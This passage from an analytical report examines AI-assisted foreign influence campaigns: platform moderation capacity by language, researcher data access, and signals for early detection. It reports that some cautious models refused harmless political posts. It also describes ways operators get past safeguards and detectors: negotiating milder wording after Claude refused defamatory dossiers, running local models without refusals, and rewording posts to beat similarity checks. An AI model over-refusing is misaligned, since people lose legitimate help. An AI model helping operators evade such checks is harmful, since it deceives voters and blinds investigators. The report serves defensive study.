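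A rehearsal in a small country would have taught the operator little about these targets, because the Human Rights Council's members and procedures have no close equivalent in national politics. The operator could have tried the social media campaign elsewhere first, but Anthropic reports no such trial. On 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted nearly identical graphics about Sudan under one hashtag, supporting the same argument as the testimony.

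Anthropic is inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. In its overview of the nine cases, it refers to ghost-written testimony delivered in a live session of the council, but in its detailed account of this case, it says it could not confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience. The detailed account is safer to rely on, because the company had a more direct view of the writing of the speeches than of their delivery.

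### Whether cheap translation removes the reason to start small

A trial run saves money when launching a campaign is expensive and the method may fail. Suppose an operator wants to reach ten countries, each launch costs $20,000, and there is a 20% chance that the method works. If the operator tests it in one country first and it fails, the other nine launches never happen. The expected saving is the chance of failure times the cost of those nine launches:

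0.8 × 9 × $20,000 = $144,000

Testing also takes time. If waiting for results would cost the operator the equivalent of $10,000, perhaps because a vote is approaching, the test is still worthwhile. But if AI cuts the cost of each launch to $500, the expected saving from testing falls to 0.8 × 9 × $500 = $3,600, and launching everywhere at once is cheaper.

These invented figures assume that AI makes the whole launch cheap, but translation is only one part of it. Suppose writing and translation originally cost $15,000, and accounts and distribution cost $5,000. If AI reduces only the writing and translation cost, to $500, each launch still costs $5,500. The expected saving is then $39,600, and a test is worthwhile again.

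The answer therefore depends on how an operation reaches people. LKM published on its own sites and promoted the articles with its own accounts, so adding countries cost little, and it launched in many within weeks. Russia's radio station in Bangui and Evrazia's food aid in Armenia required staff, premises and goods, and AI does little to reduce those costs. Operators of such projects still have a financial reason to start in one place, though the Russian projects also had local aims that explain where they started.

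AI-enabled operations worked in more than one language before the newest models appeared. In 2024 OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* described Iranian accounts that wrote articles and comments in English and Spanish, including material about the American and British elections, for five websites and more than a dozen fake personas on X. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that some AI-enabled operations relied on mass-produced, low-quality posts that drew very little engagement. Their operators seem to have preferred wide coverage to careful testing.

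When an operator launches everywhere at once, one discovery can expose the whole network, and translation does not reduce that risk. LKM's shared deployment gave investigators a single identifier for all its sites. An operator who tried five sites first would have risked much less. The trial would not need to target a small or distant country, since the operator would learn as much about the risk of getting caught from five sites aimed at Americans.

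AI lowers the cost of writing, which also makes it easier for operators to test messages on the people they want to persuade. An operator targeting American voters can now write several versions of a message and compare how Americans respond, without guessing whether Moldovans or Filipinos react the same way. The Internet Research Agency did much the same, without AI, in its hot-dog test in New York.

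## How detection capacity differs between regions

Investigators find a campaign sooner in a country that many people monitor. Much of the difference in monitoring capacity between regions comes from how many platform staff read the local language, whether outsiders have a legal right to platform data, which public bodies and independent groups investigate, and who funds them. The European Union publishes the most on language staffing and data access because its Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law, forces the largest online platforms to disclose facts they keep private elsewhere. Europe's weaknesses are therefore easy to count, while anyone comparing Africa or South Asia has to rely on scattered studies.

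### Moderators by language

Under the DSA, large platforms must report how many human moderators they have for each official EU language. The *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* by INACH, a network of groups that oppose online hate, collects the figures that Meta, TikTok and YouTube gave for late 2024. X's figures come from its *DSA Transparency Report* and count moderators by primary language.

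| Language | Meta | TikTok | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 212 | 1,524 | 4,187 | 1,117 |
| Spanish | 3,110 | 531 | 543 | 15 |
| Portuguese | 2,088 | 160 | 264 | 5 |
| French | 630 | 509 | 276 | 67 |
| German | 470 | 532 | 250 | 69 |
| Italian | 427 | 290 | 175 | 1 |
| Polish | 112 | 146 | 230 | 0 |
| Romanian | 74 | 99 | 56 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 44 | 51 | 31 | 0 |
| Bulgarian | 55 | 38 | 22 | 1 |
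| Estonian | 6 | 17 | 10 | 0 |

The companies evidently count reviewers differently, since Meta cannot be reviewing English with a twentieth of YouTube's staff. Meta's large Spanish and Portuguese teams also handle posts from outside Europe, so those two rows are a rough guide to Latin America. Comparisons between languages within one company's column are more reliable. Meta, for example, has 630 French reviewers and six Estonian ones, a ratio of 105 to 1.

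The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. Moldova benefits because it shares a language with Romania, an EU member. The DSA does not require counts for Armenian, Chinese, Tagalog, Bengali, Swahili or Hausa. The public has no equivalent figures for Taiwan, most of Asia and much of Africa.

Raw moderator counts also don't account for how much people post. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* divides the moderator numbers that platforms reported in 2023 and 2024 by the estimated volume of content in each language. On X, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had only 7% to 9% as many moderators per post as English. On YouTube, languages of the Global South averaged 55% of the English level. The study also estimates that about 16 million X users in the EU had no moderators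 for their national language. Italian had about as many moderators on X as Bulgarian, although users posted 78 times as much in Italian.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates how much hate speech such staffing can cover on Twitter. It assumes that three people review each tweet at 100 tweets an hour each, so one moderator effectively clears about 33 an hour. On that basis, existing staff could review about 25% of hateful tweets in German but only about 1% in Spanish. Reviewing 80% across the eight languages studied would cost around 16.6% of the company's annual revenue. Influence operations are harder to spot than hate speech because a single post often breaks no rule, so these shares probably overstate how much of them moderators could catch.

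Staffing has fallen since then. TikTok told the EU in 2024 that it had 6,354 moderators there (Euronews, 2024), but the latest figure is 3,738, a cut of 41% (Shopifreaks, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, 2026). Meta went from about 7,700 to about 5,900 during 2026 (Social Media Today). X had 2,294 moderators worldwide in 2023 (Dutch News, *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team*, 2023) and later reported 1,275. Companies are replacing some of these people with software, and TikTok now makes 94.1% of its removals without human review.

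More moderators would not have solved every case. Most of the Storm-1516 posts about Armenia that DFRLab studied closely were in English, the language in which X has the most moderators, and the campaigns still drew millions of views. Moderators mostly judge single posts, but finding an operation requires linking accounts to one another, and no platform reports how many investigators it has for that work in each language.

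### How well software works in different languages

The DSA also requires platforms to publish how accurate their automated moderation is in each official language. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 languages. X covered seven, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube broke the figures down by country instead.

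A detection system can have near-perfect accuracy and still miss nearly half of the posts that break the rules. Facebook reported accuracy of 1.00, precision of 0.96 (the share of flagged posts that broke the rules) and recall of 0.52 (the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught). Suppose a million posts include 1,000 that break the rules. At these rates, the system would catch 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly flag about 22 other posts. That makes roughly 502 errors in a million decisions, or 99.95% accuracy, which rounds to 1.00.

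Detection is weaker in languages with little digital text, and staffing is only part of the reason. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Content Moderation in the Global South* examined Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua through interviews and a survey of more than 560 users, and attributes part of the problem to scarce training data. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) argues that automated systems often remove harmless posts in such languages and leave harmful ones up. Wrongful removals can silence the local people who would report the campaigns these systems miss.

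Machine translation causes problems in better-resourced languages too. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* compared how people judged the same posts in Mandarin and in English translation, and found that English-speaking reviewers judged their harmfulness differently from native speakers. A Taiwanese post that relies on a local joke or a mainland turn of phrase could easily lose its point in translation.

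Software that tries to recognise AI-written text can be less reliable on English written by non-native speakers. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61% of them machine-written. They were almost always right about essays by American schoolchildren. Those detectors are old and social media posts are shorter than essays, so the figure may not hold today. But this kind of error matters in Kenya, Nigeria or the Philippines, where many people post in English as a second language and a monitor could mistake them for bots.

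Multilingual tests of detectors also leave out many of the affected regions. A 2023 benchmark by Dominik Macko and colleagues covered 11 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian, but none from South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. Without labelled examples in Bengali or Hausa, nobody can measure how often a detector fails in those languages. Researchers studying X cannot rely on the platform's own labels either. *X/Twitter*, an assessment by NetLab, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, found that X had no way to mark posts as AI-generated.

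### Legal access to platform data

Europe is the only region in this comparison with a broad legal right to platform data for research. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers access to public data, such as posts and like counts. It also lets vetted researchers request internal data to study what the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) calls systemic risks in the EU. A study of a campaign in Kenya would therefore need to show a connection to Europe.

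Researchers' right to platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act has been slow to produce data. The process for requesting internal data opened in October 2025. Seven months later, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had received access, according to Brandstätter (2026), *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the law. The breaches included X's failure to give researchers effective access to public data, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission has also made preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over researchers' access to public data, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

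NetLab UFRJ tested whether the law makes a practical difference by scoring access to data from X in Brazil, the EU and the United Kingdom. For users' posts, Brazil and the EU each scored 65 and the UK scored 66. NetLab had applied for access under the DSA in October 2025, and X rejected the request in December without further explanation. For advertising data, the EU scored 2 because X's European archive returned empty files, while Brazil and the UK scored 0.

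Everyone therefore faced the same prices. At the time of the assessment, $200 a month bought 15,000 posts and $5,000 a month bought a million. Monitoring 10,000 posts a day, or about 300,000 a month, required the $5,000 plan, which came to $60,000 a year. Only that plan and a custom one included a search of older posts, while users on cheaper plans could look back seven days. Investigators who discover a campaign late need older posts to establish where it began, so anyone trying to test a pilot claim needed one of those two plans.

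A second European tool, a public database of moderation decisions, is too slow and lacks the detail needed for early warning. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied filed about 630 million entries in six months, but the entries do not identify the posts or accounts concerned. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay was 30.9 days. That delay alone would take up about half the time between the two launches in the earlier example, which were 60 days apart.

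Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that the EU has now designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the act. In principle, this could let vetted researchers request data that only OpenAI sees today, although the first requests to social media companies suggest they would wait a long time.

Outside the EU, researchers mostly depend on what companies choose to share. The United States has no federal law comparable to the EU's. After a year of work, a British taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Brazil has a different source of leverage in its electoral court, which ordered Meta not to limit candidates' reach without justification during the 2026 presidential runoff. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026)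 says that Meta explained itself publicly there to a degree rarely seen in Europe.

### Who investigates

The EU has the densest network of investigators. Its diplomatic service reports on foreign manipulation, France has its own agency, VIGINUM, and the European Digital Media Observatory links hubs of fact-checkers and researchers across the member states. The hub covering Bulgaria and Romania and the Romanian group Funky Citizens recently found 437 political advertisements on Facebook, although Meta had banned such advertising in the EU. Facebook had labelled only 21 of them as political. VIGINUM's work on the "Stop News" operation also led OpenAI to lower its rating of the operation.

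Finding a post does not guarantee its removal, even in Europe. Campaigners at WeMove Europe reported 125 illegal posts to X and complained that it ignored nearly all of them, according to The Brussels Times' *Musk's platform X defies EU laws, permits 99% of illegal Russian content*.

The EU's eastern neighbours have capable investigators but fewer of them, and they often work with foreign partners. CivilNet in Armenia produced its two large studies with DFRLab's help. In Taiwan, civil groups and academics do much of the work that governments do in Europe. Doublethink Lab analysed the GoLaxy files, and Austin Wang's team found the AI prompt left in a content farm's post. A unit in Canada's foreign ministry exposed the 2023 Spamouflage videos aimed at members of parliament. In the United States, companies and universities now do more of the detection work.

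Local knowledge sometimes reveals what a company's data does not. Philstar spotted accounts from the Nine-emdash Line network in August 2025, two months before OpenAI published the case. INPACT's tip led Anthropic to the Russian operator in Bangui, and reporters in Trinidad established who had paid for "Do So!" when British inquiries had not. These cases suggest that regions with few moderators can still detect influence operations. But local detection has limits, since the Bangui and Trinidad findings relied heavily on leaked documents, and the Trinidad findings came years after the campaign.

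In South Asia, Anthropic found the Bangladeshi fake news videos and did not credit any local tip. Africa has its own investigators, including the journalism network Code for Africa, but *Inequalities and Content Moderation* describes the continent as a market that platforms neglect because they see little profit in it. An African group that finds an influence operation may struggle to get a company to investigate.

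### What has closed since 2024

Much of the lost capacity was American, but people in other regions relied on it.

| Loss | When | Who felt it |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdTangle, Meta's free tool for tracking public posts | August 2024 | Newsrooms and small research groups in every region |
| Much of the Stanford Internet Observatory | 2024 | US election researchers, and countries whose networks it had studied |
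| The State Department's Global Engagement Center | December 2024, and its successor in April 2025 | Foreign governments and researchers |
| The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | February 2025 | US election officials and platforms |
| Meta's fact-checking programme in the US | 2025 | American users and fact-checkers |
| National Science Foundation grants on misinformation | From April 2025 | US university teams |

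Two of these closures are relevant to campaigns described earlier. Stanford's team analysed Prigozhin's African networks when Facebook removed them in 2019. The Global Engagement Center warned in November 2023 that Russia was covertly placing articles in Latin American media, the method Dark Clark later used with more success. Both bodies looked at regions where few others did, though neither could have guaranteed an earlier discovery.

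CrowdTangle mattered most to people without institutional backing. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) discusses its closure alongside X's decision in 2023 to end free access for academics. Meta's replacement for CrowdTangle requires an application and excludes most newsrooms. Meta is also publishing its integrity reports twice a year instead of quarterly, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), so some findings will reach outsiders later.

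Facebook's fact-checking continued in the EU after Meta ended it in the US. In the first half of 2025, Facebook reduced the visibility of almost nine million items in the EU after fact-checks, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Software applied most of those reductions to copies of items already checked. Meta (2026) was still evaluating whether to extend its US changes to the EU. Fact-checkers judge claims rather than the people behind them, so losing them would affect detection only indirectly. But they see the same fakes repeatedly, and Matryoshka's operators sent their fakes directly to fact-checkers.

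### Money

The shortage of money is worst where investigators are already few. In *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape*, Feldstein (2025) introduces an essay by Jonathan Corpus Ong and Dean Jackson that describes a mismatch between what funders want and what local activists would do. Ong and Jackson call the resulting work "ineffective and extractive". A donor that pays for a report on Russian interference, for instance, may leave a Kenyan or Indonesian group with no money to investigate the domestic campaigns it sees every week. The closure of the US aid agency USAID in 2025 removed a major supporter of independent media in countries such as Moldova.

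*Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* points out that European grants often require data access, but researchers need funding to pursue that access, which favours established teams. The Commission's DSA enforcement is also understaffed, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026).

### Objections to state-run monitoring

Some of the American closures were deliberate. Critics, mostly Republicans, argued that federal agencies and the researchers they worked with had pressed platforms to suppress lawful opinions. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued, but in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing and did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment. Similar claims that the EU's Digital Services Act is a censorship law have reached tens of millions of people online.

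The available figures give little support to the European version of the charge where misinformation is concerned. EU governments sent Facebook 1,965 orders to act on illegal content in the first half of 2025, and Meta classed none of them as misinformation. It classed 391 as hateful conduct and 483 as "other", so the figures do not settle wider arguments about speech. VIGINUM's design answers part of the charge, because the agency works from public content, looks for foreign involvement and artificial distribution, and has an outside ethics committee.

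The objection is harder to answer where the government itself may benefit from a campaign. The Kenyan posts praised a serving minister, so a state monitor that looked only for foreign interference would have had no reason to examine them. BBS, the Istanbul firm behind the fake Malaysian accounts, presented its platform as a defence against disinformation when it sought Malaysia's communications regulator as a client. If the regulator had hired BBS, the firm running the fake accounts would also have supplied the state's tools for finding them.

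## Signals that could expose an AI campaign early

Monitoring by a state agency, a platform or a local newsroom depends on the traces operators leave as they work. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulate whole campaigns with up to 100,000 AI agents. They divide a campaign into ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation, and argue that nobody can identify a campaign from isolated messages. The phases fall into five broader stages, based on what someone outside the operation could notice.

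| Stage | What operators leave behind | Who can see it | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and drafting | Prompts, uploaded work reports, reused templates | The AI company whose model they use | Before anything appears in public |
| Building websites | Bursts of domain registrations, shared servers and page designs | Anyone who searches registration and hosting records | Sometimes months before the campaign peaks |
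| Opening accounts | Many accounts created in the same few weeks | The platform, and outsiders who know which accounts to check | Around the time of the first posts |
| Publishing | Near-identical articles, leaked prompts, repeated sentences | Any reader who compares several sites | Minutes to days after publication |
| Spreading | Similar meaning and timing across accounts | The platform, and researchers with bulk data | After days or weeks of posts |

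### Planning and drafting

Several requests to a chatbot, taken together, can reveal an operation that a single request rarely would, because translators, marketers and students ask for the same things. In the Chinese campaign about American data centres, users wrote to ChatGPT in simplified Chinese, hid their location and asked for posts in the voices of Americans. According to OpenAI, they also wanted code to automate logins on several platforms. One work report they asked ChatGPT to edit covered building believable personas, keeping backup accounts and anticipating Facebook's enforcement.

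Some requests to a chatbot are suspicious because few honest users would need to make them. The people promoting the International Burke Institute told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian, which goes further than the common request for more natural English.

Operators also reuse stored instructions to save time. Anthropic found files of political doctrine that operators had reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. In several cases, the company built automated detection around such habits, which should make the same people easier to catch if they return.

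When a model refuses a request, the refusal can alert the company too. Claude identified one of the false dossiers for Malaysia as material for political defamation, and the operator responded by negotiating milder wording. But models differ widely in how often they refuse. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models by asking them to write posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. The share of responses that neither repeated the claim at full strength nor made it worse ranged from 9.3% for Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A company with a compliant model will see few refusals. Some of the cautious models also declined harmless political posts, so a refusal can be a false alarm.

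Early detection can come after a campaign launches, while its audience is still small. Anthropic wrote that it disrupted LKM Company's fake newsrooms before they could build a real audience. But the network was publishing by 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers activity it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the sites had been running for at least eleven weeks before the disruption.

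### Websites

Website records are public, so a small newsroom can search them without help from a platform. It is harder to decide which similarities between sites suggest a common operator. In its study of Storm-1516's websites about Armenia, DFRLab gave the most weight to shared tracking codes, author accounts and email addresses, because they reflect an operator's deliberate choices. It treated shared servers, page designs and image files as supporting evidence. Sharing a popular hosting company or plugin proves nothing on its own.

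In the sample of 18 Armenian-language sites, six that moved to one server also received new security certificates between 18 and 29 November 2025. Two others, which shared a different server, were registered four days apart. Two sites carried the same three reporters' bylines, and the investigators could find no such journalists. Image metadata showed that pictures for two of the sites were created minutes apart.

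Some of these traces existed more than six months before Armenia voted on 7 June 2026. DFRLab and CivilNet published their analysis on 29 July, seven weeks after the vote. An alert observer could have noticed a cluster of new Armenian news sites in November, but little then distinguished it from an ordinary publisher's expansion. The shared pictures and false stories that made the link convincing accumulated later.

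DFRLab's check of Turkish news sites shows how easily apparent links between sites can mislead. Three of the outlets had used the same internet address, but never all at the same time. Other apparent matches came from Cloudflare, a service that handles traffic for many unrelated websites. Two outlets shared a byline, which ordinary syndication could explain. DFRLab concluded that the technical evidence did not support a common operator, though this does not rule one out.

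A search for bursts of domain registrations also misses operations that build one site carefully. The Burke Institute's operators registered their domain in February 2025. OpenAI exposed the campaign 18 months later, after an investigation that started with AI-generated social media posts rather than the website.

### Accounts

Operators who need many accounts often create them around the same time. Most of LKM's fake commenter accounts on X were created in the same two months as its websites. In the Chinese "Tech and Tariffs" campaign, OpenAI found accounts created in late 2025 with few followers or posts. Several of them quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. X appears to have suspended all of them without waiting for OpenAI's assessment, which suggests that X could detect the pattern on its own.

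Creation dates are much less useful when operators hire or buy older accounts. One of the busiest accounts in the Armenian campaigns was created in May 2023. It had published more than 373,000 posts, over 325 a day, and about 94% of a sample from 2026 were reposts. That volume suggests automation, but some genuine enthusiasts also repost constantly. Its appearance in 26 of the 45 campaigns is better evidence, but investigators could count those appearances only after most of the campaigns had happened.

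### Leaked prompts and repeated sentences

Operators sometimes publish their own instructions by mistake. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compares 2,646 French articles from 84 websites in the CopyCop network, which spreads Storm-1516's stories, with 2,385 human-written articles from the French press group SIPA Ouest-France. The CopyCop articles date from December 2024 to December 2025.

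They had an AI model search the propaganda for traces of prompts, and it found some on 50 of the 84 sites.

| Type of leak | Articles |
|---|---|
| The model comments on its task or its source | 115 |
| The model claims an identity, such as an expert with 30 years' experience | 81 |
| English appears in a French article | 42 |

The search found suspected leaks in 238 articles, or 9% of the collection. These figures are approximate because the researchers did not check the search against human judgments. Most of the claimed identities came from one website. Some of the English text was an invitation to subscribe by email, which a website template could have added.

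In the clearest leak, an article ended with a list of ten instructions that the model had ticked off. They included rewriting the source in French, omitting references to other media, condemning President Macron and the Ukrainian leadership, and writing positively about Putin. The wider collection is consistent with these instructions, as quoted sentences made up 11% of the average propaganda article, compared with 32% in the newspaper articles.

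The text was also repetitive. Nearly 10% of the propaganda articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles.

Anyone can spot a leaked prompt on the day it appears and then search for the same wording elsewhere. But Icard and colleagues found such traces on sites that VIGINUM and Recorded Future had already exposed, so their results don't show that searching for the traces would have uncovered the network. Operators can also correct a mistake quickly, as the Taiwanese content farm did when it deleted its leaked prompt within two minutes.

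### Tracing text to a model

Recorded Future had attributed CopyCop's articles to versions of Llama 3, which Meta lets anyone download. The operators were apparently using their own machines to run versions without the usual refusals. Icard and colleagues tested the attribution by asking several models to rewrite the articles. The method assumes that a model changes AI-written text less than human-written text, because AI-written text is already similar to what the model would write.

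The score for each rewrite is 1 minus the ratio of single-character edits to the length of the longer text. If turning a 1,000-character article into a rewrite of the same length takes 300 edits, the score is 1 − 300/1,000 = 0.7. A higher score means the model changed less.

The researchers had seven models rewrite the propaganda and the newspaper articles, using seven prompts. All three Llama 3 models changed the propaganda less than the articles, as expected from the attribution. So did Mistral and Zephyr, a model based on it, although nobody had suspected that either was used to write the propaganda. The gap was largest for Mistral. Gemma changed the propaganda more than the articles, and Qwen showed no clear difference.

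This supports the Llama 3 attribution but doesn't rule out Mistral. The difference between the two collections explained only about 2% of the variation between texts, and part of that may come from the contrast between propaganda and newspaper writing rather than from who wrote the text. The test took an average of 95.5 hours of graphics-processor time per model, so it is better suited to a later investigation than to early warning.

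### Why a single short post is weak evidence

Most influence operations also rely on posts far shorter than these articles, so detectors have less text to analyse. Icard and colleagues review the main ways of recognising AI-written text, and each has a weakness. Classifiers trained on examples work well on similar text but poorly on text from other models or in other subjects or languages. Methods that measure how predictable a text is depend on which model they use to measure it. Other methods become less reliable after someone edits the text, and hidden watermarks work only if the model's provider inserts them. Detection is also least accurate in some of the languages with the fewest moderators.

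Even a perfect detector of AI text could not by itself identify influence operations. Many honest people use chatbots to polish their posts, and operators also use human writing. The Burke Institute's operators, for example, filled its site with copied articles. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues add that real people sometimes pass on AI content that a campaign has written centrally, so the account is genuine and the post looks like an ordinary opinion.

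Building bots does not seem to make people more confident that they can spot them. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week contest in which students from 18 Australian universities built bots to sway a simulated election. The bots published about 7.1 million posts. When surveyed afterwards, the students were no more confident that they could recognise bots. The survey measured confidence, not accuracy, and responses fell from 256 in the first round to 83 in the second.

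Fake accounts are rare, which creates a further problem. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones.

| Invented numbers | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 1,000 | 900 |
| Real | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

If 1,000 of a platform's million accounts are fake, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of real accounts will flag 10,890 accounts. Only 900 of those flags, or about 8%, will be right, because real accounts outnumber fake ones by 999 to 1 and even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. To make half the flags right, the platform would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.09%.

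A good lead raises the share of correct flags more easily than a better detector does. Suppose investigators check only 10,000 accounts that promoted a suspicious group of websites, and all 1,000 fake accounts are among them. The same detector now flags 900 fake accounts and 90 real ones, so 91% of its flags are correct.

A second signal also helps. If an independent test with the same error rates checks all 10,890 flagged accounts, it will flag 810 fake ones and about 100 real ones, so 89% of its flags will be right. In practice, two tests are rarely independent. For example, both may flag a passionate supporter who posts all day in a fixed style.

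### Accounts that never change their manner

An account's history contains much more evidence than a single post. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether AI could keep up an invented political character. He wrote eight personas, such as a sarcastic, aggressive far-right one, and had four models that run on ordinary hardware reply as each persona in 180 Reddit discussions, once to the original post and once to a counterargument. This produced 11,520 replies.

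One of the four models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also scored the style, tone and political stance of every reply, including its own. The persona description affected the results more than the choice of model did. When the models had to answer a counterargument, they kept more closely to the persona's ideology and wrote extreme content more often.

Olejnik suggests that this consistency could help expose automated accounts, since people usually vary more from one subject to another. If the persona matters more than the model, switching models would not remove the pattern. But the experiment scored AI replies, not human accounts, so it gives no false-alarm rate for real people. Committed activists also tend to be consistent, and the calculation above shows how much even a 1% error rate would matter.

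### Comparing channels with one another

Researchers can rarely test detectors of coordination properly because they seldom know for certain which real accounts belong to a campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem in *TeleTwin* by creating the campaigns themselves. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025, then added invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels to the data. An AI model wrote all the campaign posts, none of which appeared on Telegram.

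Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four that promoted the campaign's claim. The researchers ran 20 versions of the campaign, generated each one three times, and scored every channel with five detectors. They measured detection by the chance that a campaign channel scored higher than an ordinary one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

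| What the detector compares | Result in favourable conditions | Result in harder conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 for copied posts | 0.36–0.53 for reworded posts |
| Shared links | 1.00 when posts carry the same link | No useful signal without one |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 when channels post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when they post over six hours |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 for reworded posts about distinctive names | 0.63–0.81 for small campaigns, busy news periods or vague claims |
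| Similar meaning | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 at one a day |

The first three detectors look for shortcuts that AI lets operators avoid easily. The detector that compares posts by meaning holds up better because it converts each post into numbers that represent its content. It can match an English post with a Russian translation, so mixing languages did not hide the campaign.

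The detector is less useful against quiet campaigns than its scores suggest. When each campaign channel carried one campaign post per day, at most about one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. In the hardest case, catching 80% of the campaign channels meant also flagging 16.6% of the ordinary ones. For a campaign of ten channels among 195 others, that is about eight correct flags and 32 false ones.

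The detector wrongly flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, 16% of the pro-Russian ones, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. The detector that looks for similar wording had a different bias, flagging 62.5% of the Israeli channels during the June 2025 war. Some groups were small, and only eight channels were Israeli. But a plausible cause of these errors is that channels relaying the same agencies or official sources resemble one another without belonging to a campaign.

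The researchers then repeated the test in a simulated version of Telegram, where AI agents played 100 of the real channels. All the detectors failed, and even the one for similar meaning scored only 0.57–0.61, because the ordinary simulated channels were about 40 times more alike than the real ones. The campaign channels also published more cover posts than before, which diluted the signal. Real platforms could start to look more like the simulation if users let AI write more of their posts.

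A campaign can also be harder to identify once it persuades others. When the simulated channels could see the campaign's posts, 10 to 15 of them began to repeat its claims in their own words, and the detector flagged some of these persuaded channels as members. A monitor who relied on similarity alone could mistake the campaign's audience for its operators.

AI-run accounts may coordinate even when nobody gives them a joint plan. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a network of 50 AI agents, ten of which had to promote a candidate and a hashtag. Telling those ten who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as letting them discuss and vote on a strategy. They formed denser ties, wrote more similar posts and reposted the same material. TeleTwin's results suggest that such simulations exaggerate how alike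 the posts would look on a real platform. But coordination increased as the agents knew more about one another, so the similarity of AI-generated text does not explain all of it.

### How the known cases came to light

The reports on the 26 OpenAI and Anthropic cases give some indication of how discoveries begin in practice.

| How the investigation began | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own detection or investigation | LKM Company, Malaysian election platform, Russian state-media editors, Iranian propaganda institutions, Bangladeshi fake news videos, MEK-linked network, campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, International Burke Institute | 8 |
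| A tip from another company | Uncle Spam and No Bell (from Meta), Kenyan posts (from OpenAI) | 3 |
| A tip from outside investigators | Central African radio | 1 |
| No outside lead credited | The other 14 OpenAI cases | 14 |

OpenAI probably found most of the 14 itself. Anthropic does not say when it first noticed each operation, so its cases cannot show which route was fastest.

Outside investigators appear only once in the table because it starts from AI companies' reports, but they did most of the work in other cases. CheckFirst, CivilNet and DFRLab identified the Armenian websites, VIGINUM and Recorded Future exposed CopyCop's French sites, and a team led by Austin Wang found the leaked prompt in Taiwan. All three discoveries relied on public traces and didn't require an AI company's records.

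### Models that no company can watch

Operators who run a model on their own machines remove the earliest signal, because no company sees their prompts or can close their accounts. Olejnik argued in 2025 that covert operators would avoid online services because these could expose their aims, but many used ChatGPT and Claude anyway. OpenAI could not determine why the two Chinese groups it exposed in June 2026 had chosen ChatGPT over the locally run Chinese models that the "cyber special operations" favoured.

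CopyCop's operators apparently used private models, but their instructions to the models and repeated sentences still appeared on public websites. When operators use private models, investigators lose the chance to notice the operation during drafting. The earliest remaining trace may be a domain registration, and an operation that uses only social media does not leave one.

More often, a company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the returning Russian operators made videos with other companies' tools. A partial view can still be enough to expose a campaign, as when OpenAI exposed the Burke Institute's website even though OpenAI's models had not written its articles.

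## What an early-warning system would need

A trace found early helps the next country only if somebody passes it on before the operators arrive. A simple sum gives the time that country has to prepare:

lead time = gap − detection delay − sharing delay

The warning time for a country is the gap between a campaign's launch elsewhere and its launch there, minus the time it takes to discover the operation and then to share the discovery with people in that country. Suppose operators launch in one country on 1 March and in another on 1 July, a gap of 122 days. If an AI company takes 60 days to find the operation and 30 more to warn the second country, that country has 122 − 60 − 30 = 32 days to prepare. If the result is negative, the campaign arrives before the warning.

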